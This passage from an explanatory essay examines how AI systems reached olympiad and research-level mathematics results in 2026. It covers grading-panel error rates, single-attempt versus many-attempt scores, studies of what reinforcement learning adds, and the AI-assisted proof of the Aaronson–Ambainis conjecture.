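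Problems that received full marks also differed greatly in how many tokens they required. The accepted proof of Problem 2 took about 40 times as many tokens as the proof of Problem 1. The system found the proof of Problem 1 after using less than 3% of the tokens it eventually used on that problem, which suggests that correct proofs were common among its first attempts. Problem 2 needed a round of criticism and repair. The two results are therefore quite different evidence of how much insight the models had.

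The 16 judgments never agreed on a proof for Problem 3 or 6, so the system submitted its highest-ranked attempts. Its graders still overrated these attempts. Their average scores implied a total of about 32 points across all the problems, and the excess over the official total came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, which earned only two official points combined. A separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 also overrated the two attempts, so models from four companies had overlooked similar weaknesses.

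More time helped on Problem 6 but not on Problem 3. NVIDIA let the search continue after the deadline, and after almost eight and a half hours it produced a better proof for Problem 6, having used 1.26 billion tokens on that problem. Independent mathematicians unofficially gave the proof four points out of seven.

### How far a strict panel can be trusted

Moshkov and colleagues also measured how often their graders make mistakes. They took 300 proofs from a run on 30 practice problems and used the jury of three outside models to decide which were correct. A false accept is a wrong proof that passes, and a false reject is a correct proof that fails:

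| Who judges, and how many must give full marks | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| General version, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| RL version, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Example-trained version, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| RL and example-trained versions, 16 of 16 (used in the contest) | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| RL and example-trained versions, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The contest panel rejected four out of five correct proofs to keep out nearly all the wrong ones. This makes sense in a system that repairs its proofs, because a false accept ends the search with a wrong proof, while a false reject usually sends a good proof back for another round. Dang and colleagues also found that a stricter grader worked better in their system than a more accurate one. The stricter grader agreed with human grades on only 28% of proofs, compared with 50% for the other, but it passed 17% of bad proofs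 rather than 27%.

Even a false-accept rate of 1.1% can be too high when correct proofs are rare. If each of 128 attempts has a 2% chance of being correct, there will be on average 2.6 correct proofs and 125.4 wrong ones. The panel accepts 18.7% of the correct proofs, or 0.48, and 1.1% of the wrong ones, or 1.38, so only about a quarter of the proofs it accepts are correct. An exact checker such as Lean would accept only correct proofs.

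The result depends heavily on how often the model is right to begin with:

| Share of attempts that are correct | Accepted proofs that are correct, 16 of 16 | Accepted proofs that are correct, 14 of 16 | With an exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26% | 5% | 100% |
| 10% | 65% | 21% | 100% |
| 50% | 94% | 70% | 100% |

With 128 attempts, the 2% model submits a correct proof 22% of the time, and no number of attempts can raise that above 26%. Both figures come from the formula given earlier for picking at random among accepted proofs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued more generally that false accepts set such a ceiling at any computing budget. They concluded that a weak model with an imperfect verifier cannot always match a stronger model's single attempt.

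These numbers are only an illustration. Moshkov and colleagues deliberately filled their sample with difficult, high-scoring proofs, so its wrong proofs were harder to catch than usual. The 1.1% is also based on two wrong proofs, one of which lost a single mark over a formality. In the run that supplied the sample, the panel accepted proofs for 25 of the 30 problems, and the jury gave 23 of them (92%) full marks. That is far better than a quarter, partly because criticism and repair had raised the share of correct proofs before the final check.

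The other wrong proof relied on a false symmetry, and a counterexample shows that its answer is wrong. The three versions of Nemotron each judged it eight times and gave it full marks all 24 times. If each judgment had an independent 50% chance of missing the error, all 24 would miss it about once in 17 million cases. The judgments were clearly not independent, so another hundred from the same models might also have missed the error.

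Other studies of model graders support this explanation. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader built on OpenAI's o3 model. The grader made errors on 28.9% of the proofs o3 had written, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% of the proofs from two other sources. It also tended to treat fatal gaps as missing details.

The problem remained in late 2026. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the 2025 US olympiad and had 20 models grade them. Two human experts agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with them. But the experts gave identical marks only 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time, so some disagreement comes from the marking scale.

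### More attempts, more criticism or a different model

Moshkov and colleagues also tested whether extra computing is better spent on more attempts or on a model with different training. They compared first-round attempts on the 30 practice problems, using the RL version as the only judge. The outside jury then marked the top-ranked proof of every problem, for a maximum of 210 points:

| First-round attempts per problem | Tokens spent on proofs | Problems with an accepted proof | Jury's marks, of 210 |
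|---|---|---|---|
| 128 from the RL version | 0.76 billion | 13 | 135 |
| 256 from the RL version | 1.59 billion | 14 | 139 |
| 128 from the RL version, 64 from the example-trained version | 1.55 billion | 15 | 159 |
| 128 from each of these two versions | 2.36 billion | 18 | 159 |

Doubling the RL version's attempts added one accepted problem and four marks, while using about the same number of tokens on the example-trained version added two accepted problems and 24 marks. With 128 attempts from each, only the example-trained version had an accepted proof for five of the 18 accepted problems, and doubling the RL version's attempts recovered just one of those five. The RL version therefore probably had almost no chance of solving most of the problems it missed, as with the small model in Iyengar's example, and a model with different training misses different problems.

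Training history matters more here than variety alone. Adding 128 attempts from the general version to those from the other two did not increase the number of accepted problems.

Revising attempts after criticism also helped more than making new ones. In a separate test, the RL version worked alone for up to eight rounds. It had accepted proofs for seven problems after its first 128 attempts and for 12 after 128 revisions of the best ones. The revisions added five problems, compared with one from 128 new attempts. The acceptance rule was stricter than in the table, so the figures are not directly comparable, and the criticism used extra tokens.

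In the same test, the general version's accepted proofs earned 34 marks after one round, and the example-trained version's earned 70. After eight rounds, the totals were 145 and 147. The additional training had doubled the score at the start, but a longer search almost erased the difference. This is a direct example of amortised search, because the example-trained version had learned to do in one round what the general version could reach through repeated failure and repair.

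Combining all three versions also mainly saved time, since variety helped a short search much more than a long one. The combined system had accepted proofs for 23 problems after two rounds, while the RL version alone needed eight rounds to reach 23. When the jury also marked the best unaccepted proofs, the combined system finished with 188 marks and the RL version with 180.

These systems were less good at recognising a promising idea early. Moshkov and colleagues tried to save computing by judging each first-round proof only three times and repairing only the best 32. For problems that the normal system had solved after at least one repair, they traced each accepted proof back to its first draft. The quick selection would have discarded that draft on 44% of these problems. Human experts read 14 of the proofs that would have been lost and found 13 fully correct. The fourteenth answered a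 problem whose statement was missing assumptions.

A system that can make many attempts can keep unpromising drafts and repair them. An AI researcher who can test only a few ideas has to choose between them at this early stage. Three quick readings by a gold-medal system's own model were a poor guide to which drafts were worth pursuing.

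## Single attempts in 2026, and experiments on what training adds

Nemotron wrote hundreds of proofs per problem to reach a gold-medal score at the 2026 IMO. Claude Opus 5, a general language model released eight days after the contest, could get full marks with one proof per problem and no outside check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with the model, describes the test. The model received each problem with an instruction to write a rigorous, self-contained proof. It had no tools and no surrounding program to criticise or restart its work, and each attempt could run to 256,000 tokens.

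The model wrote four independent solutions to each of the six problems. Three language models marked them against a rubric, and a solution passed only if all three agreed. All 24 passed. Human experts then marked one solution per problem and gave each 7 out of 7. Anthropic had decided in advance to give the experts the first solution in each set, so nobody could pick out the best ones.

If every attempt had an 88% chance of success, 24 successes in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so the average rate was probably higher than 88%. The evidence on any one problem is weaker, because a model that solved the hardest problem in 47% of attempts would still get four out of four in about 5% of tests.

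The test has some weaknesses. Anthropic ran it on its own model after the problems were public, although the model's training data ends in May 2026 and the contest was in July. Two of the three judges were also Anthropic models, which may share blind spots with the solver, and people read only six of the 24 proofs. One of the 24 solutions was a replacement. The original attempt ran out of tokens, so the testers tried again with a lower thinking effort. Counted strictly, the original attempt failed, but no verifier was involved in the decision to retry.

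None of this changes the main result much. Six solutions would take about 1.5 million tokens even if each reached the token limit, whereas Nemotron used 707 million to find the six proofs it submitted. Best-of-n sampling adds almost nothing when a model is nearly always right on its first attempt.

### Official marks and informal tests

Two Chinese companies also announced perfect scores in July 2026. According to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 both got 42 points, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. Companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu stated that it allowed no human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded its solutions. AFP does not say who graded Huawei's. The journalist Richard Chen (2026) adds in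 *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0 is the lightest of the three models in its family.

Official marking is better evidence that the proofs are correct, but it doesn't show how many drafts preceded them. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), credits the first officially graded perfect score to a self-correction mechanism. That could mean checking within one chain of reasoning, or a loop of drafts and bug reports like Huang and Yang's. The Claude test is therefore stronger evidence about single attempts, even though its marking was less official.

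Informal tests soon suggested that several other models could do the same. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported 42 points for each, according to AFP. Moonshot's model, Kimi K3, scored only 35 in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a test by Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. Differences in prompts, luck or marking could each explain the seven-point gap.

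Cline ran eight models with no internet access and one tool, for submitting the answer. Two language models marked the proofs without knowing who had written them, and a third settled disagreements. These are six of the eight results:

| Model | Best marks, of 42 | Price of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |
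| GLM 5.2 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | $0.23 |

Cline ran every model several times and kept the best mark on each problem, so these are not single-attempt scores, and the prices leave out the other runs. For example, a model that writes a complete proof in half its attempts, and otherwise earns nothing, would average 21 points on one try but about 39 with the best of four tries on each problem. Cline's graders could also pick out the best attempt by using reference solutions, which don't exist for unsolved problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash finished one mark above the gold threshold of 29, and could easily have fallen short on a single try.

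In another informal test in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 used about 700,000 tokens and $51 for the whole exam, and GPT-5.6 Sol used about 230,000 tokens and $20. Those costs are three and six times as high as Cline's, so the price of a solved olympiad is known only roughly. Even by the higher figures, both models used very little computing compared with AlphaProof, which spent days on single problems.

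### The failures inside one attempt

A single attempt can still contain a lot of trial and error. The limit of 256,000 tokens, or roughly 190,000 English words, is about eight times what Huang and Yang could get from Gemini 2.5 Pro in one query. An olympiad proof seldom needs more than a few thousand words. If it took 5,000 tokens to explore and drop an idea, the model could drop about 50 ideas on each problem and still submit one clean proof. Anthropic does not report how many tokens the solutions used or how many ideas the model abandoned.

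In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues split the reasoning of earlier models such as DeepSeek-R1 into separate "thoughts", each a different approach to the problem. In wrong answers, the models used more than three times as many tokens as in correct ones and switched approach about five times as often. More than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one thought on a correct path, which the model then abandoned. The models had enough ideas but were bad at recognising which one to pursue, a weakness Nemotron also showed when choosing between first drafts.

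That pattern might arise because hard problems cause both more switching and more errors. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) controlled for difficulty by comparing different attempts at the same question. Across ten reasoning models, the share of steps in abandoned branches predicted a wrong answer better than the length of the reasoning did. When Feng and colleagues cut the abandoned branches out of a partly finished chain and let the model continue, its accuracy rose. So false starts seem to mislead the reasoning that follows as well as use up tokens, and a person can be misled in the same way by a bad idea they have crossed out.

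Search within a chain of thought can also replace search across many attempts. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained small models on two puzzles. Some models learned to write out a search, including its dead ends, and others learned to give a solution directly and sampled many solutions in parallel. With equal compute, parallel sampling did better on Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and written search did better on Sudoku. A drop from hundreds of attempts to one therefore does not prove that a system has stopped searching, because some of the search may have moved into the chain.

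The outside judge was certainly gone, so Opus 5 had to notice its own dead ends and decide when a proof was finished. It was apparently right all 24 times. This self-checking is the useful part of the result for research with expensive tests.

The rest of the trial and error took place in training. The Anthropic report lists public and private data, text generated by other models, and extensive further training, but does not give the number of practice problems. Reasoning models generally learn from very large numbers of graded attempts, and the question is how those attempts change the model.

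### Base models with a thousand attempts

Epoch AI interpreted some of Google's 2025 results as ability that was already latent in earlier models. No model did well at first on that year's US olympiad, but Epoch's analyst thought that models such as OpenAI's o3-mini already had much of what was needed to solve a problem that Deep Think later solved. On this view, training makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

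Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models, which had learned to predict text but had not been through reinforcement learning, with versions of the same models that had. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the tests covered mathematics, code and questions about images. They measured the share of problems that a model solved at least once in k attempts, with k ranging from 1 to as high as 1,024.

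On one attempt, the trained models won. As k grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also compared the individual problems that a base model and its trained version solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 1,024 attempts each, the results were:

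| Outcome | Problems, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Both models solved it | 19 |
| Only the base model solved it | 4 |
| Only the trained model solved it | 0 |
| Neither solved it | 7 |

Training can raise a model's success rate on single attempts while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first. Reinforcement learning can cause this because making rewarded kinds of attempt more likely must make others less likely. A rare approach that happened to earn no reward in training may disappear.

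This is the strictest form of the amortised-search reading, in which training would only reduce the sampling needed to find solutions that the base model could already reach.

The saving is still useful, because a model that is right on its first try needs no verifier to pick the correct attempt out of 1,024.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes a method that needs neither additional training nor a verifier. It repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and favours versions to which the base model assigns a higher overall probability. The method raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on a standard set of 500 competition problems from about 50% to 75%, compared with about 79% after reinforcement learning. The base model's probabilities already pointed towards the correct answers, and extra computation at the time of use recovered most of what training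 would have added.

Nemotron's general version, which almost caught up with the example-trained one after eight rounds of repair, shows something similar at a much larger scale.

### Lucky answers and longer training

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times would get the right answer at least once about 64% of the time, so success within that many attempts may not mean much. Yue and colleagues therefore manually checked the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. For most of those problems, at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning.

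Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked this more systematically in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, with another language model judging the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. Many of the base model's extra successes had apparently been right answers with bad arguments. The judge was a fairly small model, and the false accepts among Nemotron's graders are a reason to treat its verdicts with caution. Still, this measure is more relevant to olympiad problems, which require proofs.

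Another reply is that the training in these comparisons was too short and too narrow. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. On some tasks, the trained model often succeeded where the starting model failed every attempt. One of these tasks was a planning puzzle that was not in the training set.

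The gains were largest on tasks where the model had been weak. On several mathematics tests, where it was already strong, the number of problems it could solve with many attempts stayed the same or fell, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) later examined this model and others in *The Invisible Leash* and found that training usually removed more rare correct solutions than it added.

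No finite number of attempts can prove that an ability is absent. A model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts will probably score zero out of 1,024. If training then makes success common, researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether training added a new ability or sharpened an existing one. The distinction matters less in practice as success gets rarer, because nobody is going to run and check 100,000 attempts at an expensive experiment.

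### Experiments where the training data are known

The argument is easier to settle on artificial tasks, where researchers control what a model has been trained on. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented functions that rearrange strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so they could not have appeared in any model's earlier training. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters first learned what each function did. The researchers then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that applied two functions in a row.

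The model became better at applying three or four functions in a row, which it had never practised. Neither practising single functions nor imitating correct solutions to the two-function problems had this effect. The model had learned how to combine what it knew, which is hard to describe as merely producing old solutions more often.

*DELTA* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested reinforcement learning on families of programming problems that a model could not solve in any of 128 attempts. With a reward only for fully correct programs, the model had nothing to learn from, so the researchers began with partial credit for each test a program passed and later switched to the stricter reward. The model's rate of complete solutions stayed close to zero for a long stretch of training, then climbed quickly to nearly 100%. Reinforcement learning had produced an ability that the starting model lacked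 by any practical standard, but it needed feedback that distinguished near misses from worse failures.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled the earlier training. They trained small models from scratch on generated arithmetic word problems, so they knew exactly which kinds each model had seen. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate at 128 attempts only when the practice problems were slightly harder than those the model had mastered. The models could also apply their reasoning to a new type of story if around 1% of the original training data had used stories of that type. The transfer failed when they had seen almost none.

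These experiments count against the strict view that reinforcement learning creates no new abilities. They also show that it creates them through small extensions of what a model can already do, with frequent feedback. All of them used models far smaller than Opus 5 and much less training. A long series of small extensions might take a large model far beyond its original abilities, but these studies can't establish how far.

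### New methods

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with reinforcement learning on *OMEGA*, a set of generated mathematics problems with matched training and test sets. The models improved a good deal on harder versions of the problems they had practised. They improved less on problems that required two skills they had practised separately, which fits the finding that practice on single functions does not teach combination. They improved little or not at all when the familiar method no longer worked and the problem required a new one. The models in *DELTA* had the same weakness on problems that differed in kind from their training.

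A perfect olympiad score is weak evidence about this last case, since familiar methods may be enough to solve new problems. Problems whose solutions did not exist when training ended would be better evidence. ArxivMath, a benchmark that takes questions from the abstracts of recent research papers, comes fairly close to this. Anthropic reports that Opus 5, whose training data ends in May 2026, scored 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them on the 49 questions from June 2026, averaged over four runs. The difference is one answer out of 196, so the model hardly needed the calculations that tools allowed.

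That is an impressive result for reasoning without outside feedback, but the questions ask for a final answer instead of a proof, and a new theorem often comes from a standard method. First Proof, a set of research problems that AI systems had not seen before, also tests the argument. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best model scored 6 out of 10 in June 2026. Opus 5 and its successors came out later. Even a current score would not show why the models failed on some problems, because a problem can be hard without needing a new method.

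### Human intuition as stored practice

If a model trained on many graded attempts has no insight, only a compressed record of what worked, the same could be said of people. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed far more pieces correctly than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but not when the pieces were arranged at random. The master's advantage depended on patterns from past games. Simon later argued that intuition is simply recognition of this kind.

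If that is right, amortised search and insight are compatible, and a good idea does not count for less because whoever had it failed many times on other problems. But people seem to need much less practice. A contestant who practises for 5,000 hours, at an hour per problem, works through 5,000 problems, while AlphaProof practised on 80 million formal statements. Nemotron's reinforcement learning used only 9,597 problems, which is closer to the human number, but the model attempted them repeatedly and had already been trained on far more mathematics than any person could read.

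Practice also needs the right conditions to produce reliable intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert judgement, concluded that the field must have stable regularities and people must get good feedback on their judgements. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well. In a field with slow or noisy results, long experience may make people confident without making them right, and the same could happen to a model trained on such results.

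An experiment could measure how far good judgement extends beyond the cases that produced it. Researchers could remove one method from a model's training data, such as the use of invariants, which are quantities that stay the same whatever move one makes in a puzzle. They could then give the model one attempt, without tools, at each of several problems that depend on an invariant, and compare it with an otherwise identical model that had seen the method. If past search explains nearly everything, the first model should almost always fail, while the second succeeds. If the first model often invents the invariant, it can reason its way to a method it never practised.

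The experiment would be expensive for a large model, which would have to be trained twice, and it would be difficult to remove the method completely from training data that include much of the internet. Zhang and colleagues showed with small models that the design is feasible. A little exposure was enough to change their result, which suggests that comparing no exposure, 0.1% and 1% would be more informative than only comparing a model trained on the method with one that wasn't.

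## Open research problems: how often AI succeeds when no solution is known

Another way to test whether a model can go beyond what it has practiced is to give it a problem that nobody has solved, so that it has no answer to recall. IMO contestants know that every problem has a solution they could find in a few hours, using methods that good students learn. With an open problem, the statement may be false, or a proof may need a method that nobody has invented.

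That last advantage depends on whether the problem is really open. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had only found solutions that others had already published. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* mentions the backlash.

Open problems also have a disadvantage as a test, because a company can try as many as it likes and announce only the ones it solves. By contrast, every IMO has six problems, so failures are as visible as successes.

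### Success rates

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Tony Feng and colleagues, February 2026) reports both failures and successes for Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that writes a solution in ordinary language, checks it and revises it. Feng's team ran Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in an online database of Erdős's questions, and human experts graded 200 candidate solutions that had passed the system's own check. The experts found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were valid proofs based on a reading of the problem that missed its point. Only 13 (6.5%) answered the intended question, and most of those problems turned out to have a solution in the literature.

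Aletheia gave a correct and relevant answer to about 2% of the 700 problems. Its own check passed about 14 unusable solutions for each useful one. Of these unusable solutions, Lean would reject the 137 with wrong proofs, but it could accept the other 50, which were correct but didn't address the intended problem, because Lean checks a proof only against the statement that someone typed.

OpenAI had a higher success rate later in the year. On October 6, 2026, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The commentator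 Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model mostly got a single prompt per problem, which suggests that people did little to steer it.

The 9% includes partial progress, and OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. The rate could be much lower on a harder list, so the increase from Aletheia's 2% is only a rough sign of improvement. One prompt can also start many attempts in parallel, so the 9% doesn't measure how often a single attempt succeeds.

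Alex Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. If each failure took as much computing as a success, the whole effort took the equivalent of 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each problem with a result, which is still very little for a research result.

At such a low success rate, accepting even a small share of the wrong proofs matters. If the model wrote a plausible proof for all 4,000 problems and 372 were correct, a grader that accepted those 372 and 5% of the wrong ones would be wrong about roughly a third of the proofs it accepted.

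About 45% of the October manuscripts came with computer-checkable proofs, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). The other nearly 400 need another kind of check, and Chen notes that OpenAI warned of possible errors in results without a formal proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. Three is a small share of the total, but it includes only the withdrawals made within a day.

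### What the failures cost

OpenAI had released a smaller set of results in August 2026. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten solutions or major advances by an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model, all with Lean proofs. They include new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, a long-standing claim about infinite groups. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. From the wording, this appears to be the total for all ten, although Willison (2026) read it as less than $2,000 each.

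Willison objected that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent such sums on without solving them. If the August model succeeded on 9% of problems, the rate in the October release, and failures cost as much as successes, each result would have cost almost 11 times as much. That is about $2,200 by what OpenAI apparently meant, or $22,000 by Willison's interpretation. Even the higher figure is only a few months of a researcher's salary, so the results were probably still cheap. Unreported failures matter more for judging insight, because a model that solves ten problems out of ten has better ideas than one that solves ten out of 110.

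Failures can cost much more when a system calls on many models. The best entry in First Proof's second set of problems, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, could query a "council" of other language models when it got stuck. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told Scientific American that a wrong answer from such systems sometimes cost almost $1,000.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Success rates don't show how a model found its solutions. The most useful case for studying that is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a question about quantum computing that had been open since the late 2000s. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI), announced the solution. PSI's research system, which runs copies of an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and Lean accepted it.

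The conjecture is about formulas such as this one, an example of PSI's in which each x is 0 or 1:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5. Flipping x₁ changes it by 0.2, and only when x₂ is 1. The influence of a bit is the square of the change from flipping it, averaged over all inputs, so x₄ has an influence of 0.25 and x₁ has 0.02. Let d be the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term, and let v be the variance of f. The conjecture is that if f always stays between 0 and 1, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are.

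This matters for quantum computing because the probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a formula of this kind. An ordinary computer can estimate it by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit. If the conjecture is true, this method takes few enough steps to rule out an exponential quantum advantage on yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. Earlier results for general formulas guaranteed only an influence that shrank exponentially as d grew. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026), the paper behind the announcement, guarantees an influence of (v/d)⁷.

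The proof relies on certificates, which are sets of bits that settle the answer whatever the other bits are. If the question is whether a string contains a 1, any single 1 is a certificate for "yes", but a certificate for "no" has to include every bit. Other researchers had already shown that formulas with small d have small certificates, in a weighted sense. The missing step was to prove that a formula with such certificates has an influential bit.

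Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang had proposed a way to do this in 2023. In simplified form, their idea was that short certificates for "yes" alone should force some bit to be influential. A counterexample is the function that splits its input into 1,024 groups of ten bits and answers "yes" if any group is all 1s. Every "yes" has a certificate of only ten bits, yet flipping a given bit changes the answer for only about one input in 1,400. Adding one bit to each group and doubling the number of groups roughly halves that chance.

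Turturean's inequality avoids the problem by using the certificates for both answers. In the example, a certificate for "no" needs a 0 from each of the 1,024 groups, so not all the certificates are small. The inequality also uses average certificate sizes instead of the largest size. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), in which four experts explain the proof, identifies the averaging as the new ingredient. A version with the largest sizes already followed from known results but was too weak to prove the conjecture.

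The hardest part of the proof is a matching problem. Each input with the answer "yes" needs a partner, also a "yes", that is close to its exact opposite. Certain bits must differ between the two, and there is a limit on how often each of the other bits can be the same. Blanc and colleagues note that counterexamples with only three bits rule out the natural approach, which is to start with any matching that respects the limits and repair the pairs where the required bits don't all differ.

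The proof instead adds up all possible matchings, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign, so that many cancel. This sum is the determinant of a matrix. It isn't zero, so at least one matching survives the cancellation, and any matching that survives can be repaired. Blanc and colleagues call this step "magical". It generalises a lemma that David Reimer published in 2000, and they know of no simpler alternative.

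### A new idea or a wide search?

Turturean's paper includes a timeline of the run. Copies of the model first brought in Reimer's lemma and a related inequality from the literature, and set themselves the goal of a version for weighted certificates. The timeline then lists the order in which they proposed each main step and the order in which they proved it. Steps with the same number in the last column were proved together:

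| Step | Order proposed | Order proved |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality linking both kinds of certificate to an influential bit | 1 | 3 |
| Combining the results for all thresholds of the formula | 2 | 6 |
| Inequality for pairs of opposite inputs | 3 | 1 |
| Inequality for all pairs of inputs | 4 | 3 |
| Determinant inequality | 5 | 1 |
| Matching theorem | 6 | 3 |
| Averaging over less important bits | 7 | 7 |

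The system proposed the key inequality first and later found the determinant argument that proved it. That looks like work towards a goal. A blind search would more likely prove many small facts and then find that some fit together.

However, a timeline of a successful proof naturally leaves out the dead ends. This one omits how many copies ran and how many ideas they abandoned. Turturean says that the copies searched for, proposed, combined and tested ideas, so there was some trial and error. It is also unclear how much PSI's surrounding software contributed, and Aaronson (2026) says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he doesn't know.

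Another group, with expert knowledge and help from a strong public model, failed to find the central idea, which helps to show how hard it was to find. In *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) report that they had worked on the problem for four months with ChatGPT 5.6 and 6. They reached ideas similar to those in their eventual proof, but found nothing that could serve the same purpose as Turturean's inequality. Four days after his paper appeared, they had a short proof that used a special case of the inequality. This comparison doesn't show whether better judgement or more search made the difference, because PSI used a different model and may have used far more computing.

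The system probably had a new idea and found it through a directed search of unknown size. Results from this literature can be combined in far too many ways to try blindly, so the model must have chosen well at several points. It could also test its choices very quickly. There are only 256 yes-or-no functions of three bits, and a computer can check a proposed lemma against all of them in a moment. A system can therefore run quick experiments in mathematics long before it has a finished proof for Lean to check.

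Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years. He was surprised that it was missing from OpenAI's October release, since he assumed OpenAI had tried it. If he is right that OpenAI tried it, one system may fail on problems that another can solve at about the same time, and the 9% is not a stable measure of what AI can solve.

Later results surprised experts more. One concerns the exponent of matrix multiplication, the number ω for which multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes roughly n^ω steps. Many researchers had been confident that ω was 2. In October, OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4, and in late November it proved that ω is exactly 9/4. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected proving any value above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem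 in computer science. This surprise is good evidence that the proof needed something new, but it doesn't show how many ideas failed first.

Poor citation can make an idea look newer than it is. Turturean's paper credits earlier work in detail, which helps outsiders judge it, but the models in First Proof left out many citations. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), mathematicians made a broader complaint about OpenAI's August papers, arguing that the company should meet the same academic standards as they do. OpenAI replied that it was meeting those standards and would make small updates.

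### Solving and understanding

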